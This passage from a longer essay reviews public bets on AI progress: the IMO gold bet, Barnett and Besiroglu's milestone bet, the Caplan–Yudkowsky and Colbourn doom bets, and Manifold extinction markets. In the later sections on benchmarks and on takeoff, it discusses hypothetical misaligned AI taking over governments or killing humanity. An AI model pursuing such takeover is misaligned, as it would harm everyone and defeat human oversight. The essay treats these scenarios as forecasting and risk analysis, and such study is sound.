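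Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano gained no credit against him. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only log₂ (0.96 ÷ 0.92), or about 0.06 bits. The result counts more against the reader who offered in 2022 to bet that an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem", as defined, than to win gold. The commenter from the Romanian jury, who expected gold to be much easier, judged this better.

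### An easy exam with a high cutoff

Epoch AI argued that the gold medals were weak evidence of new AI capabilities because of bad luck with the problems. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and one rated 50. AI had already solved problems at least as hard as those five, but none nearly as hard as the sixth. The results therefore placed AI's ability somewhere in the very wide range between "medium" and "brutal".

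Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Publicly available models also did fairly well on the 2025 IMO. In tests by the evaluation project MathArena, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 and came close on problems 4 and 5, but only with the best of 32 attempts chosen in each of four trials. Soon afterwards, a UCLA professor claimed to have got all five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro with careful prompting and no further training. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Epoch AI wrote about it.

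Problem 3 shows roughly what "medium" means here. It is about functions on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition. The condition holds for every pair of integers, so a contestant can substitute convenient values, then prime numbers, and learn something about the function each time. These obvious steps lead to the solution, and the AI proofs used them too.

Problem 1 fits the argument less well. It concerns ways to cover a triangle of points with a given number of straight lines. A person can notice that if there are four or more lines, one must lie along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so the problem reduces to the case of three lines. The two experimental models proved this with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they could not picture the triangle. Epoch AI guessed that they had simply needed more time to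 think. Still, no publicly available model solved problem 1 in MathArena's tests, even though Chen rated it the easiest of the six. The experimental models had therefore improved on the public ones in some way.

The easy 2025 exam improved a system's chances of gold, but by less than it would have if the cutoff had stayed at the previous year's 29. The jury sets the cutoff after the marking, and it rose to 35 because many students found the same five problems manageable. Suppose a system can solve every problem rated up to 25 and nothing harder. On a typical exam it solves four problems and scores 28, which is enough for gold in some years but would have been one point short in 2024. In 2025 it would have solved five and scored 35, just enough for gold.

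Epoch AI compared the 2025 systems with those of a few months earlier. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, when the best theorem prover had solved two problems from the whole history of the IMO. The 2025 result could therefore add little to what people knew about AI that spring and still be a large surprise to someone forecasting in 2021.

Epoch AI did credit the models with one real advance, in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs from each company were free of logical gaps. Computers cannot check a proof written in ordinary language, although mathematicians largely agree about whether one is valid. If a model can learn to meet such a standard in mathematics, it may be able to do the same in other work where experts recognise a good answer but cannot write a test for it.

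### How general the models were

OpenAI's researchers thought the method was more important than the medal. Wei said they had found new general-purpose techniques in reinforcement learning and in the use of computation while answering, rather than using a narrow method built for the IMO. He compared a series of tests by the time top human solvers need for each question: about 0.1 minutes for the earliest (a set of primary-school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for an American school contest with numerical answers, and 100 minutes for the IMO. Brown added that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had thought for seconds, while the new one thought for hours.

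A sceptic replied that mathematics is a poor test of whether a method is general. In principle, a computer can check any proof that has been translated into a formal language, so a model might learn something like an internal proof checker, which wouldn't help it run a business. DeepMind's specialised systems had also reached silver, which suggests that a high score does not require general intelligence. OpenAI had not published enough about its training to settle the point. Google DeepMind's model had received hints and a collection of solutions meant for the IMO, although serious contestants get far more preparation. Both companies did show that a language model can write these proofs without Lean, but they still needed evidence from other fields to support their claim that the same techniques would work equally well there.

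Several mathematicians doubted that the result was strong evidence about AI's ability to do research. Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles, but said some or all of them might be solved soon or might already have been. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, agreed that contest skills sometimes help with original mathematics but thought other skills mattered far more. AI's performance on research problems is better evidence of its research ability than any contest result, but much less of that evidence existed in July 2025.

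### What Christiano had got wrong

Christiano had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that each need their own idea, and the AI systems' failure on problem 6 is consistent with that. Most of the problems they solved were also of the kinds on his list. Problems 1 and 4 were the easy ones, problem 2 was geometry, and problem 3 was close to a functional equation. Problem 5, about a two-player game, did not fit. But problems 1 to 4 were worth only 28 points in total and gold required 35, so the systems also needed problem 5 to win gold.

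He was more wrong about the kind of system that would win. He had mainly worried that a theorem prover would get an exam that happened to suit it, but the winners were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

Just before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. He considered this a bigger reason for his likely loss than the biases that had pulled his estimate down to 8%. If he was right, he had given progress at least this fast roughly a 10% chance. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see such a result one time in ten, so a single case is not enough to tell whether his expectations were too low or he was unlucky. But he was judging his 2021 expectations from memory, and he said he did not trust his hindsight.

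Christiano had said in 2022 that his promised updates, towards earlier transformative AI and a hard takeoff, would be smaller if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, both of which happened. By July 2025 his starting figures were also more than three years old, and he had seen a great deal of other AI progress since giving them. His promise therefore gives the direction of the update but no usable numbers.

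The case for thinking a hard takeoff more likely depended on whether the medal came from a small engineering effort or from the gradual growth of large models, and it came from both. OpenAI's team had three members. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown credited most of the work to Wei, who had suggested they might succeed if they pushed "for a couple of months". This resembles the small project with a sudden success Yudkowsky had in mind. But the team started from the models and computers of one of the best-funded companies in the field, and Google DeepMind reached the same score at the same time by a somewhat different route. That looks less like a lone breakthrough and more like the steady progress among many competitors that Christiano expected in areas where companies invest heavily.

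### The open-source condition

Neither winner met the IMO Grand Challenge's open-source requirement, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had left out of their bet. OpenAI called its model experimental and did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind planned to give its model to a group of trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers to its most expensive service.

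If the two men had kept the requirement, the gold medals of July 2025 would not have counted, and Christiano would have won his eighth of a bit.

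## Barnett and Besiroglu's bet against short timelines

The 2025 gold medals also counted towards a bet made by people outside MIRI. On 9 April 2022, eight days after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against anyone who thought AGI was close, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Barnett had already taken part in the argument over the Olympiad bet.

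Barnett and Besiroglu were answering another LessWrong post from the same week. Its author had read several new AI papers and thought it "very possible (>30%)" that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. The author urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement whose donors funded much of the work on AI safety, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu considered the claim strongly overstated and feared that it would push those leaders into acting hastily. The author retracted the post the next day and praised the bet as a more constructive form of dialogue.

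### Seven milestones and two deadlines

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur before a deadline. Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3:1, staking $3 to win $1.

| Milestone | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | An AI scores more than 80% in every subject |
| MATH, a collection of school competition problems | An AI averages more than 90% without a calculator or the ability to run code |
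| APPS, a collection of programming problems | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems at the first attempt, passing every test |
| A very large training run | A laboratory trains one model with more than 10^30 FLOP, or with computation worth $1 billion at cloud prices |
| IMO gold | An AI meets Christiano's terms, whether or not its makers release it |
| A dish-handling robot | A robot washes, unloads and stacks dishes with an error rate below 1%, taking less than 120% of the human time |
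| Tesla's self-driving software | It makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting those that a human driver prevented |

The bet required public evidence for each milestone. The first three needed a published score from an AI that had not trained on any of the test questions. The robot's makers had to report how often it failed, and the Tesla figures had to come from Tesla. An AI system could therefore have one of the required abilities without meeting the milestone.

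Of the two thresholds for the training run, $1 billion and 10^30 FLOP, only the $1 billion mattered in practice. At the 2020 price used in Cotra's model, $1 billion bought about 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost around $10 trillion.

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on 2030. Some readers thought the terms were unattractive for anyone with short timelines. One complained that the 2030 version tied up a stake for eight years for a 33% return, and that the winnings would be worthless if AI had killed everybody by then.

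When Barnett took the 2030 bet, he said he would probably lose it. At 3:1 odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so he could think AI would probably reach two milestones by 2030 and still want his side of the bet.

### Two early concessions

Barnett's confidence fell within three months. In June 2022 Google announced that Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, had scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. He then gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet, exactly the probabilities at which each bet had an expected value of zero for him.

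Barnett thought he had learned more about MATH than about AI. People, including the dataset's creators, had described it as a collection of difficult competition problems. When he finally downloaded it, he found many that only required substituting numbers into a formula, some of which the Wolfram Alpha calculator could solve. The 6.9% score came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small model even then. One critic replied that if better prompts and cleaner data could raise the score so much, existing models had been more capable than anybody had noticed, which was a reason for shorter timelines. The critic offered a second bet with a harder milestone in place of MATH, but Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and knew of no good replacement.

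On 4 November 2022 a note on the original post announced that Barnett now expected to lose. He explained why in *Updating my AI timelines*, published that December. Experience with language models, including ChatGPT, had convinced him that reliable multi-step reasoning was a weaker barrier than he had believed. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise their training budgets, and had not thought enough about AI speeding up AI research. A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037. He cut his estimate of the delay due to regulation from 20 years to between three and ten, and moved his own median for transformative AI from around 2070 to about 2047.

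Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Readers were already claiming that the takers had won. One cited GPT-4's average on MMLU, and another cited the British government's plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett pointed out that the terms required more than 80% in every MMLU subject, and that the $1 billion had to be spent on a single training run. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

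### What Barnett thought he had got wrong

Shortly before conceding, Barnett reviewed each milestone and decided that the bet had been bad even for someone with medium or long timelines. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so he no longer thought that 80% showed much competence. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were routine. He had missed a DeepMind paper showing that incorrect programs could pass all of the APPS tests. For the IMO, he had relied on Christiano, who had exaggerated how difficult gold was. He had meant the Tesla milestone to require human-level driving, but most people drive much more than 100,000 miles in their lives. He still thought he had been right about the robot.

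The training run was his clearest mistake, because he only had to extend a trend to avoid it. The computation used in the largest runs was doubling every six months, so it would grow 128-fold in three and a half years. The bet's terms allowed for prices falling by 30% a year. At that rate the cost of the largest run would rise about 37-fold, so if it was $27 million at the start, it would be about $1 billion at the end.

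In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons the bet went badly for him: his timelines were too long, and he had not thought carefully about the milestones. A forecaster can lose because of poorly considered milestones without being wrong about AGI, so the bet is hard to use as evidence about his timelines.

One reader thought he was being too harsh on himself about MMLU. Experts scored around 90%, but ordinary people scored only about 35% and GPT-3 about 45%, so 80% was a demanding target when he chose it.

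### The milestones on 1 January 2026

By the first deadline, AI had reached at least two milestones, MATH and IMO gold. That was all the takers needed to win, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both bets if they had held out.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed the MATH threshold in 2024. OpenAI reported a score of about 95%, although on a sample of 500 problems instead of the full collection. The o1 system card, a safety report by OpenAI (2024), is dated 5 December, more than a year before the deadline. The gold medals followed in July 2025 and counted toward this bet because it used Christiano's terms.

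The MATH result is in doubt because models may have seen the problems in training. A reader commenting on the bet cited a 2024 paper that tested models on MATH problems with the numbers changed, and called it significant evidence that they had. Another reader objected that competition problems use numbers chosen to work out neatly, so changing them can make a problem harder for anybody, and that the paper did not test humans on the new versions. A third pointed to a similar check on GSM8K, an easier set of word problems. The company Scale wrote a new set of equal difficulty, and the GPT and Claude models did nearly as well on it as on the original. Memorisation also cannot explain the IMO result, since those problems were new, and systems able to write five correct Olympiad proofs probably would not need to have memorised MATH to get 90% of it right.

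OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, while *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) measured 82.4% using the same simple prompts for many models. Both figures are averages over the benchmark's 57 subjects, but the bet depended on the lowest-scoring subject.

That was probably virology. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts check 100 questions from each subject, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions. The official answer was wrong for roughly a third of all the virology questions checked, so an AI that always chose the correct answer would have scored at most about 70%. To pass 80%, an AI would have had to reproduce many of the mistakes. The most likely way to learn those mistakes is to train on the test, which the bet's terms excluded. None of the ten leading models that Gema and colleagues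 compared scored more than 60% on the original virology questions, but all scored at least 86% once the faulty questions were removed.

So the milestone, as Barnett and Besiroglu wrote it, was close to impossible, even though Barnett later considered it one of the weak ones. In 2024, the models' limited ability was an obstacle as well as the bad questions. None of the ten models exceeded 77% in college chemistry or professional law, even on the sound questions. Later models may have done better in those subjects, but no amount of ability would have been enough to meet the milestone in virology.

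The bet's outcome did not depend on the remaining four milestones, and their status is less certain. A reader who later reviewed the terms thought AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones and neither of the physical ones. That assessment is too generous on MMLU, and the reader gave no score for APPS. A training run may have passed $1 billion at cloud prices, but AI companies rarely publish enough to calculate the cost as the terms required. Without published failure rates, nobody could claim success for the robot or the Tesla software.

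In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet. Both had already conceded, but the market still depended on whether the milestones were met. Barnett had said he could win only if something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks he had picked.

Other readers' forecasts from 2022 show how hard the individual milestones were to predict. One reader, who worked with robots, expected that AI would not reach the MATH or IMO milestones even by 2030, and thought MATH would need significant algorithmic improvements. Another expected AI to reach all seven milestones by 2024. The person who wrote the retracted post thought MMLU and APPS were the most likely to be reached, and was unfamiliar with the mathematics that decided the bet.

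### Whether the odds contradicted the alarm

Barnett and Besiroglu offered the bet as a challenge to the retracted post, but several readers thought the two were compatible. The post put the probability of dangerous AI at just over 30%, while the bet made sense only for someone who thought two milestones were more than 50% likely by 2026, or more than 75% likely by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should consider the milestones far more likely.

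How much more depends on what that person expects if AGI is not close. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI is a few years away, in which case two milestones are certain to occur by either deadline, and a 70% chance that it is not, in which case they occur with probability q. The taker should accept if

0.3 + 0.7q > 0.5 for the 2026 deadline, or 0.3 + 0.7q > 0.75 for 2030

The first requires q to be above about 29% and the second above about 64%. The alarm's author could consistently have refused both bets by expecting AI to progress slowly in the worlds where it was not about to become dangerous, so the shortage of takers was only weak evidence that nobody believed in short timelines.

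The same assumptions give a rough idea of what the authors' defeat should do to the 30%:

probability of short timelines after two milestones occur = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q)

The answer is 68% if q is 20%, 46% if q is 50%, and 32% if q is 90%. Barnett's claim that he had chosen easy milestones implies that q was high, so he could lose the bet without learning much about when AGI would arrive.

Losing the bet supports short timelines only to the extent that reaching two milestones was unlikely under longer ones. One reader went further, arguing that Barnett should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029 instead of transformative AI in 2047, because the bet was meant to test the claim about three to seven years and Barnett and Besiroglu had lost. That conclusion doesn't follow, since failing to refute a claim does not establish it.

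### Benchmarks and AGI

Barnett's main defence was that a "huge gap" separates AI doing well on a few benchmarks from AI reshaping the economy. AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and when it mastered one, somebody usually invented a harder one that came a little closer to what people meant by general intelligence. He had chosen benchmarks because he wanted a fair bet with people who expected a hard takeoff, since even they would expect AI to do well on tests before AGI arrived.

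A critic thought this gave too little weight to how general the methods were. If neural networks could pass these tests only fourteen years after AlexNet, AGI was probably not many years away. A system that could invent a method for solving a new mathematical problem might well do the same in AI research. The critic also argued that a warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act on it, and that if Barnett and Besiroglu lost, everybody would find out too late.

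Other readers doubted that AGI would need to pass the milestones. Barnett said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while cars still could not drive themselves and robots could not wash dishes. One reader replied that an AI could become dictator of every country without being able to do either. The retracted post's author described how this might happen, with an AI that was extremely good at writing software but understood the physical world little better than the systems of 2022. Driving and handling objects need very good models of video and a lot of control engineering, which may have little to do with the intelligence needed to write software. The milestones are therefore poor proxies for AGI, since AI could meet several of them decades before AGI, or reach AGI without meeting them all.

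Events by 2026 do not settle this. AI won Olympiad gold, but the bet's conditions for the robot and the self-driving car apparently remained unmet. Barnett could cite the difference as evidence that AI takes a long time to get from passing tests to changing the economy, and people who feared an AI that was brilliant at software but clumsy with dishes could cite it in support of their view.

Barnett and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different events. Barnett's 2047 was his median for the year when world output would first grow by more than 30%, or something comparably significant would happen. He allowed for delays from regulation and war, and for a 15% chance that the whole picture was wrong. He also wrote that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it had that effect on growth. A commenter on his update agreed that regulation might keep AI out of most jobs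 for years without much delaying when it became an existential risk. Yudkowsky's verdict depends on when AI becomes an existential risk, so Barnett's date cannot be compared directly with the nine-year median in MIRI's 2023 poll. Barnett's median also depended heavily on how AGI was defined. Over two years, it had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

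## The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world by 2030

One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that the winnings would be worthless if AI killed everyone before the deadline. Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had already made a bet that avoids this problem because Caplan paid first. He sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan (2017) published them in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

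Neither the odds nor Yudkowsky's reasons for betting support some readers' inference that he thought the world had at least an even chance of ending by 2030. The bet was still open in October 2026, and so was a larger one with the same structure, which Grilo (2024) announced in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*.

### What counts as the end of the world

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" at the deadline, even if an AI has taken over every government and killed 99% of the population. He also wins if somebody who wanted to end the world used an AGI under their control to do it. If the world ends because somebody built an AGI and turned it loose, thinking it was a great idea, the AGI counts as misaligned and Yudkowsky wins.

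Yudkowsky cares most about the resources in the universe that humanity could one day have used. Under his definition, the world has also ended if no biological humans remain and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of those resources to things of little human value. He specified that if everybody still seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of anything like an AGI, neither man can argue that they are living in a simulation or that a hidden AGI is deceiving them.

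These terms require much more than the arrival of AGI. Someone could expect AGI in 2027 and still take Caplan's side, either because its makers might align it or because it might need more than three years to kill everyone.

### Why the optimist pays first

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the result. A pessimist who bet on human extinction this way could lose but never collect, because everyone would be dead if the pessimist were right. If the optimist pays in advance instead, the pessimist can use the money for as long as the world lasts, and the optimist makes a profit if the world doesn't end.

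Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment how this differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the only real difference was that two prominent people were going on record with predictions. Caplan partly agreed, describing the deal as primarily a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 in thirteen years by investing it elsewhere.

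Caplan also depends on Yudkowsky to repay him. One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his belief in doom, since someone who is sure the world will end has little reason to save for a debt due afterwards. Caplan could have asked for collateral, but if Yudkowsky had to lock away $200 to receive $100, he would have less to spend than before and gain nothing from the advance. Reputation is probably enough security for a $100 advance between two public figures.

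### The implied probability

Let p be the probability that misaligned AI ends the world before 2030, and r the yearly real return that Yudkowsky could have earned on his money. He receives $100 at once and, with probability 1 − p, pays $200 thirteen years later. The bet breaks even for him when the $100 equals the present value of what he expects to pay:

100 = 200 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)^13

which gives

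p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 ÷ 2

| Real return per year | Value in 2017 of $200 due in 2030 | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| 5.5% | About $100 | About 0% |

Cotra once wrote as though Yudkowsky gave doom by 2030 a probability of more than two-thirds, because she had read the $100 and the $200 as two-to-one odds. Yudkowsky pointed out that half of the $200 is Caplan's own $100 being returned, so each man risks $100 and the odds are even before interest. Cotra agreed that she had misread the unusual format. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was typical of how people made his views sound more extreme than they were, and noted that several people whose judgement he respected had apparently not corrected it.

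The right value of r depends on what Yudkowsky would otherwise have done with the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term US government bonds paid 1.6% a year after inflation at the end of 2022. At that rate, the break-even probability of doom is about 39%. Grilo found that global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022, so for a pessimist who would otherwise have bought a stock fund, the break-even probability is only about 6%.

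If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere, the bet reveals even less about how likely he thought doom was, because the end of the world would cancel a bank loan too. Anyone choosing between the two loans would do better to borrow from the bank if its real rate is below 5.5% and from Caplan if it is higher, however likely they think doom is.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) used this point against people who expect doom. He wrote that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Chow and colleagues made a related argument that if investors expected extinction, they would save less and real interest rates would rise, so low rates suggest that investors don't expect it within the next few decades. One reply to their essay was that interest rates can stay wrong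 indefinitely. Traders normally correct a price because they expect to profit when others notice the error, but if the error is about extinction, they may never get paid.

Caplan's argument is strong against someone who is nearly certain of doom and cares mainly about personal spending. It is much weaker against someone who gives doom a 40% chance, because that person thinks they will probably have to repay the debt. It also doesn't account for people who want to use their money to reduce the risk, and who would be poorer in the futures they are trying to bring about.

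### Whether Yudkowsky's median was near 2030

Scott Alexander wrote in his explainer on *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had given Caplan even odds on doom by 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". Taken at face value, those odds would put Yudkowsky's median date for AGI at 2030 or a little earlier, since AGI has to come before doom.

Yudkowsky explained his reasons in a comment under Caplan's post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. He had been on the same side as the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, a group chosen for their accuracy, in both bets. He had also underestimated AlphaGo, whose success helped persuade MIRI to move its dates earlier. Caplan had meanwhile won all of his bets again, including one that Trump would not concede the election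 by a certain Saturday. Metaculus later said Caplan's public winning streak went back nearly two decades.

Yudkowsky proposed to bet that the world would end, in order to combine Caplan's talent for winning bets with his own talent for losing them. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's abilities. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He was at least mostly joking, and he wanted to lose. If he made the bet to help the world survive, the break-even calculation doesn't put even a lower limit on his probability of doom, because it assumes he was trying to make money.

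Yudkowsky allowed readers to infer only that, when he humorously imagined what he could get from Caplan's luck, his intuition was that survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask". That suggests he felt doom before 2030 was a real possibility and survival much beyond it was a lot to hope for, but it doesn't suggest a number. Bensinger, who worked with him at MIRI, thought the bet was too jokey to deserve much weight, though perhaps not completely unrelated to dates Yudkowsky would endorse on reflection.

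In a more deliberate statement from 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody held a gun to his head and made him infer a distribution from his own actions, he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. The bet's deadline falls in the first fifth of that range. He added that the lower end partly reflected how little he thought he could do in under eight years. The range is compatible with a median of 2030, but a median in the later 2030s or the 2040s fits at least as well. The collective estimate that MIRI published three months after the bet also left open a substantial chance that AGI would arrive after 2035.

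The uncertainty about p also limits how much credit Caplan can claim if the world survives to 2030. If Yudkowsky's probability was 50% and Caplan's was practically zero, Caplan gains log₂ (1 ÷ 0.5), or one bit. If Yudkowsky's was 6%, Caplan gains about 0.09 bits. Yudkowsky can't get credit for being right, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if the world ended.

A commenter under Caplan's post described an older bet on a different part of Yudkowsky's argument, his belief that a misaligned superintelligence would be fatal. The commenter had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a misaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. The commenter mentioned no deadline, and the bet hardly depends on when such an AI arrives. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of both things happening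 is below 1%. But $10 is too little to show much confidence, and somebody who thought superintelligence would never be built could also take his side.

### Yudkowsky's trades on Manifold

Yudkowsky's bets on Manifold, at up to 40% for extinction by 2030, look like stronger evidence about his timelines than the joke with Caplan. In a normal market, someone who buys a share at 40% thinks the event is at least 40% likely, because the share costs 40 mana (Manifold's play currency) and pays 100 if the event happens.

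But Manifold doesn't pay out the optimist's money first. A trader who bets correctly on extinction will be dead when it happens, and so can profit only by selling the shares at a higher price beforehand. Yudkowsky seems to have understood this. On a market about AI killing more than 5% of humans before 2030, a commenter who appears to be him points out that in most such cases AI kills everyone. Traders could win only on the narrower question of whether AI would kill half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement", which the commenter called not very likely. Buying shares in extinction at 40% was therefore mostly a way of stating an opinion, at a small cost in play money.

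People who expect humanity to survive have little reason to correct the price. In September 2024 Manifold showed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Someone certain of survival could pay 93 mana, Manifold's play money, and get back 100 mana after more than five years, a return of about 1.4% a year. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck therefore thought that such markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a reply to Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more mana have more influence on the result.

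The prices are also inconsistent with one another. A second market on almost the same question was at 12% at the time, but Manifold was going to cancel it in 2027, so no trader could expect to profit from the final answer. In a discussion of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, which covers every cause, a trader noticed that its price was lower than the price of extinction by AI alone. Extinction from any cause can't be less probable than extinction by AI, because it includes extinction by AI. The trader blamed the incentives and the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

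### Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has bet larger sums on the pessimistic side. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000 at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation in January 2028. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. He had previously given mainly to AI safety, and he arranged the bet to have more money for animal welfare.

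Unlike Yudkowsky, Colbourn gave explicit probabilities. He thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom, and he saw about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay Grilo. The last two probabilities imply at least a 56% chance of AGI by the deadline (0.5 ÷ 0.9). The loan lasts only about 3.7 years, so interest matters much less than in Yudkowsky's case. At a real return of 5%, the break-even probability of doom is about 40%, compared with 6% for the 2017 bet.

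Colbourn's 50% is above that threshold, but a commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, still thought he had made a bad bet. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI himself and repaid about €15,000 four years later, whereas losing the bet would mean paying Grilo the equivalent of 21% a year on top of inflation. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might rise above 15%. Those loans were still cheaper than the bet, but he had other reasons to make it. He believed that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more than twice as much as money in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the risk. Other commenters disliked the second reason, because observers can infer less about someone's beliefs from a bet made for publicity.

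Grilo's main risk was that Colbourn would survive and not pay. He calculated that the bet would beat a stock fund if he received at least 60% of the money, and he trusted Colbourn enough to go ahead. Colbourn found it harder to win the trust of strangers. He was willing to bet up to $250,000 and offered his house as security, but somebody had told him a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have required him to lock up far more than he owed, in case prices fell. He had also hoped to bet against somebody who dismissed the danger, but most of the offers came from effective altruists who shared some of his concern.

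Caplan found a second taker, Colbourn, in 2026 and paid him $250. Colbourn will owe Caplan $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, the deadline Yudkowsky accepted in 2017. Caplan considers this a much better deal than his first bet because it would double his money in less than four years instead of thirteen. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if he thinks the world is quite likely to end by 2030 or he has no cheaper way to borrow.

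## Takeoff predictions that Christiano and Yudkowsky could not turn into bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the Olympiad because they could not find a bet about takeoff itself, which Christiano expected to be gradual and Yudkowsky expected to be sudden. In the chat that MIRI posted on 22 November 2021, they spent about two hours looking for an event before takeoff that they would predict differently.

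Christiano had proposed a test in *Takeoff Speeds*, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth. He put growth at the time at 3–4%, which would double output in about twenty years. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

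### How a sudden takeoff costs time

Two people who agree on the year AGI arrives can still disagree about how much alignment researchers will get done before then. Suppose AGI is nine years away. To use invented figures, researchers have a 2% chance per year of solving alignment while they have only weak AI to study, and a 20% chance per year once they have powerful AI to study and to help them. If powerful AI arrives four years before AGI, their chance of success is about 63%. If it arrives one month before, their chance is about 18%, barely more than the 17% they would have without it.

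A sudden takeoff also makes a careful builder's lead less useful. Being six months ahead helps only if the builder can spend that time studying a system that is still weak enough to study safely. Britain's AI Security Institute raised a similar concern in its *Technical primer*, published in November 2026: if AI speeds up AI research, progress could outpace people's ability to measure what systems can do, assess the risks and test safety measures.

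Christiano also thought the world would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky doubted this would help. Covid had alarmed governments too, he said, but rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He thought everybody would still die in Christiano's gradual scenario, so his verdict did not depend on a sudden takeoff. Christiano's relative optimism relied much more on takeoff being gradual.

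### Thresholds and small steps

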